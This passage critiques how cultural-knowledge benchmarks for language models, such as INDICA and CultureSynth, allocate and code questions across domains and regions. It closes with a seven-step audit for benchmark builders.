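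Thin coverage of a domain can also produce misleading findings about it. *CultureForest* compared how different models ranked the countries within each domain. When models judged the options separately, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.71 for etiquette and 0.33 for family, which the researchers took as a sign that models differ more on culture-intensive subjects. But with little more than one family item per country, chance could easily change the rankings. In the open-ended version of the test, family had the highest correlation of all eight domains, at 0.96. Such a large difference between the two versions suggests that the results reflect the few questions used more than anything about family life.

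### Objections and replies

A taxonomy can reflect the outlook of the people who made it. In *CultureSynth*, for example, the United Kingdom and Ireland, Canada, the United States and Germany have their own headings for law, while all of Africa shares one. Writing the same number of questions for each heading would give Canadian law as many questions as the law of more than 50 African countries combined.

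The Outline can also lead a model to suggest unsuitable topics. For INDICA, GPT-4 suggested potlatch practices (ceremonial gift-giving among Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest), intertribal sign languages, and the role of criers and heralds. The prompt for topics hadn't mentioned India, so the model was probably repeating examples from the Outline's definitions. The researchers dropped all three topics.

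This is a good argument against using a taxonomy to set topic shares, but a weaker one against using it as a checklist, because even an imperfect list can help a team notice that it has nothing on inheritance. The anthropologists who compiled the Outline included family and law, but the INDICA team left them out. Residents can also correct a list. In the tool that Ziems and colleagues built, the starting topics came indirectly from an anthropologist's list of human universals, but residents could replace them. Asking a model to correct the list is a poor substitute. *CultureSynth* prompted GPT-4 to answer "from a local's perspective", which didn't put a local in charge, though it may have produced more detail.

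A test builder who fills every category can still end up with weak questions. Under traffic, one of INDICA's sample questions asks which side of the road people drive on. The answer is a legal rule, but tourists learn it soon after they arrive. Quotas can make this problem worse, because a team that has to write a set number of law questions by a deadline will accept easy ones. Builders can address this by testing depth separately, giving the questions to both residents and people from elsewhere. If the outsiders do nearly as well, the questions add to the count for law without testing much local knowledge.

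Another objection is that countries are not cultures, and INDICA provides the best evidence for it. Of its 515 questions, 132 had an agreed answer within each of India's five regions, but only 52 of those (39.4%) had the same answer in all five. Answers varied most on festivals and rituals, where 2 of the 109 questions had one answer across the country, compared with 12 of the 53 on traffic.

Some of this variation comes from strict matching rules. Madhusudan and colleagues treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. GPT-4o initially marked 88% of the pairs of regional answers as matching, and human reviewers cut this to 59%. The sample was also small, with five people per region. Still, some differences are plain, such as bull-taming at harvest festivals in the South and kite-flying in Central India.

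A single national answer key can therefore reward a model for treating one region's customs as the whole country's. When the researchers left the region out of a question, all eight models chose Central Indian answers between 24.7% and 28.8% of the time, compared with about 20% for an even split. A national key based on Central Indian customs would mark those answers correct.

An obvious remedy is to specify which group each question is about. Naming the country is enough for some laws, but a question about inheritance in India has to mention the family's religion, because different rules apply to Hindus and Muslims. This needn't require new questions for each group. INDICA asked the same 515 questions in all five regions and got 1,630 regional answers. The main difficulty is finding people from each group to supply and check the answers.

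The last objection is that cutting questions about meals could remove some of the knowledge of kinship, rank and religion that critics want more of. DeepSeek R1 failed to recall *baseprah*, a communal meal in Borneo at which people of different social status eat together to express unity and shared responsibility. INDICA's sample questions on eating cover which foods a guest shouldn't refuse, how a family sits at a formal meal, and which hand people eat with. A program that searched for food words would count most of these as food questions.

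Filing each question by what a person must know to answer it deals with much of this problem, and builders can record the setting separately. If 30 questions in a set take place at meals, but 18 require knowledge of dishes, seven of family rank and five of religious rules, only the 18 count as food questions. Coders need to be strict, because they could otherwise file almost any recipe question under kinship if it mentions a grandmother cooking. A question belongs under food if someone who knew only the dish could answer it.

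### An audit for builders

The following procedure would catch most of these problems, and a small team could carry it out.

1. Decide what the score should measure and for whom. Set a target share for every domain before anyone writes a question, and give a reason for each domain left out. If law is missing because the test is about table manners, readers should know that.

2. Set a minimum number of questions as well as a share. About 80 questions give a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points when a model gets 70% right. Eight domains would need 640 questions, slightly more than the 611 that INDICA had before its last filter. Comparing countries or regions within a domain takes about 80 for each of them.

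3. Show the category list to residents before generating anything. Ask what a newcomer would get wrong after a year in the country, not only what makes the culture distinctive. Include people of different ages, faiths and regions, and let them add headings.

4. Count topics after every step: the category list, the seed concepts, the raw output, the removal of duplicates and the quality checks. Keep the rejected questions. If law falls from 12% of the raw output to 4% of the final set, the filter needs attention more than the model does.

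5. Give human writers the same instructions as the model and mix the two sets of questions. Have two coders label them without knowing who wrote which, using what a person must know as the main label and the setting as a second one. Publish the rate at which the coders agree.

6. Test a sample from every domain on residents and on outsiders. Ask the residents whether the answer is right, for which groups it holds, and whether people still follow the custom. *CultureSynth* paid between $0.57 and $1.71 per question-and-answer pair for its checks, depending on the language. At those rates, checking all 640 questions would cost about $365 to $1,100, though finding annotators for a small language could cost far more.

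7. Report accuracy for each domain with its margin of error, and calculate the total under at least two defensible sets of weights. If two models change places, publish both rankings and explain which users each one suits.
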